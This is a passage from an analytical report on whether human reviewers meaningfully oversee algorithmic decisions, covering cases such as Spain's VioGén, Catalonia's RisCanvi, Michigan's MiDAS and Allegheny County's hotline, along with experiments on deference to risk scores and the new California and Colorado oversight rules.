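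Eticas (2024), a group that audits algorithms, examined VioGén from the outside. In a passage of its findings in the AI Incident Database, Eticas calls VioGén "in practice, an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". It also found that officers raised the assessed risk less often when they felt overworked. The ministry dismissed the audit because it drew on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. Eticas accepts that its sample was not representative, but the ministry's objection is not very persuasive because the ministry had refused Eticas access to the data needed for a better study.

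In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation to the software to assess the risk of lethal violence, which can raise a woman's risk level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The revision probably gave more women extra protection than years of individual overrides, though police officers still had to provide that protection. The ministry now runs a successor, VioGén 2.

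### Prisoners in Catalonia

Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate five risks, including violent reoffending, self-harm and failure to return from leave. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings into the software, which rates each risk as low, medium or high. The prison service considers the ratings when it decides on temporary leave, transfers and parole.

About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi are "validators", who check whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a senior official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators reach the same result as the software "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is his estimate, not a published count. Camps also stressed that a rating, whether low or high, doesn't determine whether an inmate is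 released.

Because officials are formally free to reject a rating, judges treat the prison administration as the real decision-maker, so prisoners would find it very hard to appeal against the rating. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR "has a big hole for these cases". An official who agrees with nearly every rating can thus remove a prisoner's protection against automated decisions while providing little protection themselves.

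RisCanvi is still in use. Euronews (2024) reports that the Spanish firm Dribia, which had access to official data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it found that the tool did not identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. A validator might notice this in a particular case, but an error that affects a whole group is much easier to correct in the formula.

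Some prisoners have no current rating to review. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid assessment at the time because staff had not done one or it had expired, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, but updating it won't help if the assessments are missing.

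### What an override rate can show

An override rate shows the maximum number of errors that reviewers can have corrected. If software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officials change ten results, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If the software is wrong in only ten cases, the same ten changes could have corrected every error.

| Share of results that are wrong | Most errors caught if officials override 1% | Most errors caught if officials override 5% |
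|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

These are best cases, in which officials change only wrong results. The worst case is always that officials correct no errors, because every override could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A high override rate can also be a bad sign. If software errs in 1% of cases and officials override 5%, at least four of every five overrides are mistakes.

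RisCanvi is one of the few systems with published accuracy figures, though they are old. A 2014 official report found that it rated 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of the prisoners reoffended.

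In a group of 1,000 prisoners, about 110 would reoffend, and RisCanvi would rate 25 of them as low risk. It would also rate 383 of the 890 who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. In total, 408 ratings would not match the outcome. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings could have corrected at most 50 of these, or about one in eight.

It would be unfair to blame the validators for the other 358. A prisoner with a 30% chance of reoffending will probably not reoffend, but "medium" may still have been the right rating. A prison service may also prefer false alarms to missed dangers, though the developers have since adjusted the thresholds to reduce false alarms. To judge the validators, we would need to know how many ratings a careful person could have corrected with the information available at the time. No one has published that number for RisCanvi or the other two systems.

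### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 to detect benefit fraud. Until August 2015, the software decided many cases and their penalties by itself and referred others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed and published the outcome in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

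| Who made the fraud finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from a first, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The University of Michigan (2024) was still repeating it. The final 85% is the better figure for findings by software alone. In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought it had paid people too much but no longer thought they had meant to cheat, so neither figure means that these people had been entitled to all their benefits.

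The findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, but 44% of them were still wrong, which is a terrible result for a process with a human in it. Many of the mistakes came from spreading a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter, which the agency had done in 72% of the reversals in an interim count of these cases (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

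Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $400 a week, so she appears to have had earnings in the five weeks when she reported none. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An honest and careful investigator who followed it while the benefits agency still used it would have reached the same false conclusion as the software.

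Only 15% of the reversals happened because staff reached the claimant and learned something new. Individual review is best at finding mistakes caused by missing information about the claimant, as with the loan applicant's secret address, and much worse at finding mistakes in the rule reviewers have been told to apply.

The gap between 85% and 44% can't be attributed to the investigators alone, because nobody assigned them cases at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the investigators' cases also involved contact with the claimant. People who answered may have differed from people who had moved and never saw the letter. Government Technology reported that the software-only cases also went back as far as 2007. A contractor had warned that older cases were harder to handle, partly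 because the agency had converted their data from an earlier system.

The comparison has another problem, which works in the opposite direction. The table includes only people whom the agency found guilty of fraud, so it omits anyone the investigators cleared. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags in both groups were wrong at first, and that investigators upheld all 15 correct ones. To reduce the share of wrong findings to 44%, they would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 wrong flags. They would then have been very good reviewers who overrode more than 70% of all flags. If the cases they received were stronger from the start, they may have rejected very few. The agency didn't announce how many people the investigators cleared, a figure that would settle the question.

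Appeals would not have fixed this. They had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. The other 93% depended on the agency reviewing its own work. The agency promised more than $20.8 million in refunds, and a class of claimants later won another $20 million in a settlement.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said that trained staff made every fraud decision from August 2015. But John Philo, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, said in spring 2016 that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases" (Michigan Public, 2016). A court settlement in early 2017 made the new practice binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017).

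### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if it includes people only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automated process. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation, so that an organisation can't avoid them by adding a powerless employee.

Wagner proposes seven signs of such a system. The four that concern time, qualifications, information and authority resemble the regulators' tests of meaningful involvement. Wagner also asks whether reviewers get support for stressful work, and whether the system was built to serve them or they must adapt to it.

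The remaining sign is liability. Wagner argues that the more legal blame falls on the operator, the more likely it is that the organisation put the operator there to take it, although one might expect liability to make people check more carefully. Wagner's example is a police officer who searches airline passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officer can hardly ignore a tip, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm, but is personally liable if a search turns out to be unlawful.

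Wagner's test of authority includes how often reviewers disagree with the software, and Wagner considers it highly likely that those who do so "only very rarely" lack real agency. This goes too far as a general rule, since reviewers should rarely disagree with excellent software. It is a reasonable presumption when an organisation can't show how accurate its software is, as was the case in Poland. *El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish study that discusses VioGén and RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act is ineffective in practice, but the override rates alone can't support so broad a claim.

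### Why officials go along with the score

Experiments have found that people tend to defer to machines. The Polish clerks deferred to their system even though they distrusted it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes this to working conditions, including unclear policy, electronic surveillance, managers' expectations and the question of who would be responsible. A more recent study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected these conditions.

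The rule on justifications is the most obvious cause. A Polish clerk could agree with one click but had to write an explanation, which a manager might read, to disagree. When people were waiting, even a clerk with firm doubts could decide that a borderline case wasn't worth explaining. An agency could remove much of the bias toward agreeing by asking for a short reason for either decision or, if that takes too long, for all disagreements and a random sample of agreements. This would also show the agency whether clerks had a reason for agreeing.

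Blame probably matters more when a mistake can cost a life. If a validator accepts a high rating and keeps a harmless prisoner inside, nobody is likely to find out. If the validator lowers the rating and the prisoner attacks someone, the override is on file under the validator's name. Following the score is safer for the official in both cases, whatever is best for the prisoner or the public. In Spain, an officer who raises a woman's risk level faces less risk of blame but has to find colleagues to protect her, which may be why overworked officers raise levels less often.

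More training wouldn't change these incentives. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, argue that human intervention "will not work without human governance". They want organisations to plan for it in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data, and to keep checking it while the system runs. They also point out that the person affected has no right to learn who reviewed the decision. A job seeker in Poland could not easily tell whether a clerk had considered the profile or clicked past it.

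### Whether more disagreement would help

In Michigan, the administrative law judges who hear appeals also disagreed often, reversing or changing 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. The agency said this was because hearings often brought out facts it had not had before. The judges were also independent of the agency and saw only cases in which someone had objected. Their record supports giving reviewers new information and some distance from the first decision, but it doesn't show that a clerk with the same file and the same manager would do better by disagreeing more.

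In Catalonia, prisoners might be worse off if validators overrode RisCanvi's ratings more often. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, whose group has studied the tool for years, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient, so more overrides might mean fewer people get parole with no gain in accuracy. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) had people predict reoffending using a version of the tool. But participants don't have to answer for a release that goes wrong, so such a study can't fully reproduce a validator's position.

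When officials override a risk score, it is hard to tell from later events who was right, because the override itself affects the outcome. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk level and nobody attacks her, the extra protection may have worked or she may never have needed it. If a validator raises a prisoner's rating and he stays in prison, nobody can observe whether he would have reoffended after release.

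A simpler method would extend the Dutch regulator's idea of blind decisions by having a second official assess a random sample of cases without seeing the score. If the two officials disagree with each other far more often than the first disagrees with the software, the score is probably influencing the first official's decisions. The second official would sometimes be wrong too, but the agency could have a panel examine the cases on which the two disagreed, including some in which the first official wrongly agreed with the software.

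## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

When an official accepts a risk score, the agency rarely learns whether a careful person should have rejected it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving participants cases with known outcomes, showing only some participants the software's advice, and comparing the answers. In most of these experiments, people have been bad at telling good advice from bad. The best evidence from a real office is more encouraging, and it helps explain when a human reviewer is worth having.

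### Risk scores for defendants

After an arrest, an American court decides whether to hold the defendant until trial. Many judges see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to commit a crime or miss the trial if released. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online to make the same kind of estimate. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw a score from software that Green and Chen had built to resemble the tools courts use. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew which had broken the terms of their release.

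The researchers scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, and participants without the software's advice did hardly better, averaging 0.756. Those with the advice averaged 0.786, but the software alone scored 0.807, and most participants who saw its advice would have scored higher by copying it.

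Participants also judged their own performance and the software's poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their opinion of the software's accuracy was unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. The finding about the software is weaker evidence of poor judgment, because nobody had told them how any of the cases turned out.

Green and Chen measured the influence of the software's prediction as (t − c) / (r − c), where r is that prediction, c is the average prediction of people who didn't see it, and t is the average prediction of people who did. If c is 30%, r is 50% and t is 40%, the influence is 0.5. When the software predicted a higher risk than people did without it, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The software did not use race. Participants responded partly to race itself and partly to prior convictions,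 which were more common among the black defendants and which the software had already taken into account.

A more accurate estimate of risk doesn't guarantee a better decision, because a judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty, and an agency that lends money for home repairs has to weigh an applicant's need against the risk of default. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, studied both situations with 2,140 lay participants. Seeing an algorithm's risk score improved participants' estimates but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. This shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9% in the bail cases and reduced government aid by 8.3% in the loan cases. Officials who use a score could therefore change a policy without anyone deciding to.

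None of these participants was a judge, and judges can be much less likely to follow a machine's advice. Kentucky's software recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share released that way rose to only about 35%, according to research that Green and Chen cite.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may wrongly accept a machine's advice because of automation bias, which is trusting the machine too much, selective adherence, which is following advice when it fits a stereotype, or both. Warning reviewers that software makes mistakes might reduce automation bias but do little about prejudice.

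Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested in the Netherlands whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from the algorithm. In a follow-up, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

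Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants and found neither pattern. They suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. Comparing the algorithm with a human expert also fails to detect automation bias if people trust both equally and too much.

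*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

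About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones, and they could overrule the fair AI to act on that preference.

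Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. Choosing between the two applicants at random would have matched the advice about half the time, so these professionals were not simply approving what the AI recommended. The Commission's summaries emphasised different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both can be true, because the professionals often disagreed with the AI but not in a way that removed its discrimination. A high override rate would therefore not have shown that women were protected from that discrimination.

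The advice had a much stronger effect in a 2025 University of Washington experiment that imitated language models' recommendations. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names or affiliations signalled their race. With no advice or neutral advice, the 528 participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

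None of the four candidates was better than the others, so these participants could use the advice as a tie-breaker. That makes their deference easier to excuse in a single choice, but an employer that makes thousands of such choices would still discriminate. The researchers also controlled the advice instead of using a live model. With a current model, reviewers can ask questions about its choice and get arguments for it, which could make them either more deferential or better informed.

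### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For most calls, software uses county records to give the screener a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the children are to be taken from their home or reported again. The screener decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the score for removal from the home is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

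After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault put wrong data into some of the calculations, often by returning a zero where records existed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Researchers could not ethically have run this as an experiment, because they would have had to deliberately give screeners false information about children at risk.

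Screeners ordered an investigation in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but in only 57% of those the software had mislabelled as mandatory. They did better when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families mostly agreed with the screeners. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

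The screeners still sent investigators to 57 of every 100 families whom the software had wrongly put in the mandatory group. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that they noticed when a score was too high. The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the software should have produced, and some scores differed only because the records changed as a case developed. The study therefore tests whether people notice bad data, not whether they would notice a bad formula, such as the wage averaging that Michigan's fraud investigators followed.

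### Why the screeners did better

The screeners knew things that the software did not, because they had the caller's account and could open the county records it had misread. In the bail experiments, participants saw the five facts the software used and, beyond those, only the defendant's race and gender, which they should not have used. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately showed their professionals the same kinds of facts that the generic AI used. A reviewer in that position can outperform the software only by reasoning better from the same facts, which people seldom do when predicting someone's behaviour.

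How people respond to a machine's advice also depends on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. In forecasting, researchers more often find algorithm aversion, in which people stop using good advice after seeing it fail. A forecaster has no hidden fact to discover, and even an excellent forecast will often look wrong afterwards.

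Allegheny's screeners had also learned to judge calls before the score existed, so they had practice forming their own views. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. If they wouldn't, an early study of a new system could overstate how well its human safeguard will work once most of the experienced staff have left.

Workload affects how much of this knowledge reviewers use. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on a machine. Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, similarly says that overseers in practice are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

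Reviewers may also make less effort even when they have enough time. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI advice of varying quality while they assessed nearly 8,000 CVs. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. A company that improves its software may therefore need to check its reviewers again, because an error rate measured with the old version could be too low for the new one.

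Disagreeing was harder than agreeing for screeners in Allegheny, as it was for the Polish job centre clerks, but the screeners still closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. Needing approval to disagree evidently isn't enough to make people accept every recommendation. The consequences of a mistake may have mattered more. An unnecessary visit distresses a family but is unlikely to end a screener's career, whereas a child's death after a closed case might. That could be why screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Online participants had no manager to convince and no one to protect, so we can learn little from them about how fear of blame affects reviewers.

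### Judging first, feedback and explanations

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a score. They assigned 1,156 people to bail cases and 732 to loan cases, had each person make 40 predictions, and randomly varied what people saw. The table shows the gain from each arrangement, which is the share of the performance gap between unaided people and the software that it closed. A gain of 0 means participants did no better than people without the software, and 1 means they did as well as the software alone.

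| What participants received | Gain, bail | Gain, loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| The score, after making their own prediction | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| The score, then the real outcome of each case | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Having people make their own prediction before seeing the score worked best. It also cut the racial difference in how strongly the score raised predictions, from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of the benefit came from practice, because even the predictions these participants made before seeing the score were better than those of people who never saw one. But the improvement was small in absolute terms, from 0.774 to 0.782 on the scoring rule for bail, and these participants were no better at recognising which scores to distrust. The method also requires two judgments per case, so a busy agency might use it only for some cases, as the Dutch regulator suggests.

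Feedback on real outcomes made people's predictions worse. Each outcome was yes or no, so a prediction of 30% looked wrong whatever the defendant did, and many participants responded by predicting 0% or 100%. Fairer feedback would tell people how many of all the defendants they had rated at 30% went on to break the terms of their release, but Green and Chen did not test this.

Participants given an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score were no more accurate than those who saw only the number. In the loan cases, those given explanations relied more on the score when it was more accurate, but in the bail cases they relied on it more when it was less accurate. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports a separate experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

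Allegheny's software gave no explanations, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have helped or hurt. A screener who saw that the software had counted no earlier reports might have spotted the fault. But a neat summary might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. Explanations are probably most useful when reviewers can check them against something, as the loan applicant could if the bank told her about the blank address field.

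Some measures target prejudice instead of general inattention. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal their unconscious associations, according to HRD, which left most of the bias in place. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals about the generic AI, but the professionals followed it no less often than the fair one. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can't show what effect the warning had.

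None of these researchers tested reviewers with planted errors, the "mystery shopping" that the Dutch regulator recommends. The fault in Allegheny came closest, and it shows how much such a test can reveal. But the test needs enough planted errors to be precise. If an agency plants 50 wrong scores and its reviewers catch 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. A test of that size would identify a team that catches almost nothing, but it couldn't reliably rank two ordinary teams. The agency would also have to stop each planted error before it affected anyone.

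### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 40 policies that require people to oversee the software governments use. Green argues that people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. Legislators who worry that a risk score discriminates may accept it once the law gives an official the final say, even though the score is no fairer. If the score then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official.

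American courts have relied on similar reasoning. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and stressed that courts should use discretion with each defendant's score. Green and Chen point out that this assumes people can tell when a prediction is poor, which their own participants couldn't do even though they had complete discretion.

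In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warns against treating human involvement as an antidote, even under stricter definitions that require it to be "meaningful." *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* proposes shifting the burden to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

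The experiments support Green's claim about people's abilities much better than the claim about legitimacy. None measured whether a promise of human review makes anyone accept worse software. Researchers could easily study this by describing the same flawed system to two groups of legislators, mentioning a human reviewer to only one, and comparing how many in each would approve it.

### The moral crumple zone

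A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The term compares a person with limited control to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

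Airline pilots are a standard example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American rules hold the pilots responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains. One of Elish's cases is the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, but an account that mentions only those mistakes leaves out the design that put them in that position.

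Elish's historical cases show how blame can shift to the operator, but not how often this happens. They also don't imply that operators are never at fault. A screener who closes a case without reading an alarming report deserves blame in a way that a screener who has only forty seconds to read each report does not.

The law may also make reviewers more responsible for decisions while the software makes them feel less responsible. Green and Chen cite research on a "moral buffer", in which people feel less accountable because the automation seems to be in charge. Telling reviewers they are personally liable could make them more careful, or it could make them more likely to follow the score, as fear of blame may do in Catalan prisons.

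### The case for better-designed review

Defenders of human review can accept nearly all the laboratory results and still reject Green's conclusion. Their best reply is that the experimenters gave people little chance to succeed. The table compares the studies on this point.

| Study | Reviewers | What they knew that the software didn't use | Did they filter out bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, bail and loans | Lay people | Race and gender in bail cases, nothing in loan cases | No |
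| Gaudeul and colleagues, generic AI | Personnel and banking staff | Nothing about the applicants | No |
| University of Washington | Lay people | Nothing that made one qualified candidate better | No |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Trained screeners | The call and the correct records | Partly |

The pattern supports the defenders, but Allegheny is the only study in their favor, and it differs from the others in many ways besides the information reviewers could see. Its reviewers were experienced, the cases were real, and the errors came from missing data. A better test would take one group of trained staff and randomly vary whether they could see the original records. If access made no difference, the defenders would need another explanation for the Allegheny result.

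The article in The Parliament Magazine gives other examples of successful oversight, such as drivers who take control of a self-driving car in danger and users who spot false statements by chatbots. The chatbot example is weak, because nobody knows how many false statements the same users believed. However, the article argues that the EU's AI Act should require tests of whether human oversight works, not that readers should trust such oversight in general. Walter (2023) similarly argues that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

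That is close to what Green wants from government agencies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often reviewers would pass and what should happen when they fail. If a bank's reviewers missed most planted errors, the bank could give them more time and better records, then test them again. Green would also ask whether the bank should use the software at all, a question that better reviewers can't settle.

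Any such test should use the organisation's own staff under their normal workload, since the performance of a rested volunteer with ten cases is a poor guide to that of an employee with three hundred. It should also include plenty of correct advice, to show whether reviewers are simply rejecting everything. A reviewer who does so will catch every planted error but will also wrongly refuse applicants whom the software had rightly approved.

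## New laws in California and Colorado

In the experiments, reviewers did best when they could see evidence the software had missed. Three new American laws differ on whether a reviewer has to look for such evidence. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with California privacy regulations that let people opt out of some automated decisions or appeal them. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect the same day and offers a human review after an unfavourable decision. From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will require employers to have a person check the software's grounds for disciplining or dismissing someone. None has an enforcement record yet, so we can judge only their wording and the incentives they create.

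The loan applicant with the secret address can serve as one test case. A second is a warehouse worker whose employer dismisses him because software counted too many late arrivals, several on days when he had medical appointments.

### What takes a business outside California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. They apply when a business uses "automated decisionmaking technology" for a significant decision, such as one about a loan, housing, a job or healthcare. The business must give notice of the technology before using it, offer an opt-out unless an exception applies, and explain its logic and the outcome to any affected person who asks.

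The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to use and interpret the output;
- reviews the output and other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

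If the reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules don't apply to the business, so the people affected get no opt-out, appeal or explanation under them. The second condition is fairly demanding. A British hiring manager who rejects low-scoring candidates without opening their answers would fail it. But the test sets no minimum time per case, and it doesn't depend on how often reviewers disagree with the software or whether they can do so without getting into trouble. Polish job centre clerks feared they could not.

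The business initially applies this test to itself. An article in the National Law Review told companies that with enough human involvement they could "avoid the burdensome compliance activities". That is a fair reading of the rules, and it shows why a company might hire a reviewer without caring much what the reviewer does.

### How the California rules narrowed

The first drafts would have covered many decisions that a human makes. CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning its output is a key factor in the decision. The rules would have applied to a manager who relied heavily on a score, even if the manager had full authority to ignore it. The agency formally proposed the regulations in November 2024, cut them back in May 2025 and adopted them that July.

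| Subject | Drafts of late 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a human makes | Covered if the output is a key factor | Not covered if the reviewer meets the three conditions |
| Insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Covered | Dropped |
| Behavioural advertising | Opt-out | Dropped |
| Notice after an unfavourable decision | Required | Dropped |
| Software for security, fraud prevention and safety | Exempt from the opt-out in some cases | No such exception |

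Only the last change favoured the people affected. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) considered the loss of the advertising rules a dramatic reduction in scope. The missing notice may matter more to the loan applicant. She would learn about the software before she had any reason to object to it, possibly in the same document that tells her what data the lender collects, and the rules would not require the lender to remind her after refusing the loan.

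Businesses had pressed for a narrower definition. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that opt-outs should apply only to decisions without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency not to overregulate the AI market, according to StateScoop. The agency explained that it wanted to start with the riskier uses, simplify compliance and bring its rules closer to those of other jurisdictions.

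Michigan's fraud findings were worse when software made them alone, which supports the agency's argument about risk. But investigators also got many findings wrong, and a rule like California's would not cover those cases if the investigator met the three conditions.

Some public comments opposed the chamber's position. One warned that deleting all references to artificial intelligence would let companies claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that replaces human decision-making, including AI. This seems right. The definition of human involvement is a much larger gap, though the agency has left itself room to close it. When the board adopted the rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart said, "Nothing is written in stone," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

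### An opt-out or an appeal

The California rules don't require a business to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They also make exceptions for some decisions on admissions, hiring, pay and the allocation of work. The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, and will presumably consider how many people would use each.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and its software would refuse 3,000 of them. Two applicants in 1,000 would opt out, roughly the rate at the US border, and one in 20 refused applicants would appeal. The times per case are invented.

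| What the lender does | Cases a person handles | Time per case | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an opt-out | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Offers an appeal instead | 150 | 30 minutes | 75 hours |
| Has someone glance at every application | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 28 hours |
| Has someone review every refusal | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 250 hours |
| Has someone review every application | 10,000 | 5 minutes | 833 hours |

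The opt-out takes the least work because hardly anyone uses it. A lender might still prefer the appeal, since people who expect a low score have the most reason to opt out, and the lender can't know in advance how many will. The appeal is also better for the woman with the secret address, because it comes after the refusal.

A ten-second glance at each application doesn't meet the legal test, because nobody can review an application and other relevant information in that time. Glancing takes more staff time than the opt-out, but a lender that claims to meet the test avoids the notices and explanations as well in practice. It won't tell applicants that software decided, so few of them will have grounds to complain. Until someone inspects its records, a lender that spends 28 hours glancing at applications gets the same exemption as one that spends 833 hours reviewing them.

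Reviewing only the refusals would protect applicants at less than a third of the cost of reviewing everything. Under the California rules, the lender has little reason to do this, because the software would still approve the other 7,000 applications without human review and the lender would still owe those applicants notices.

### A person to corroborate a dismissal

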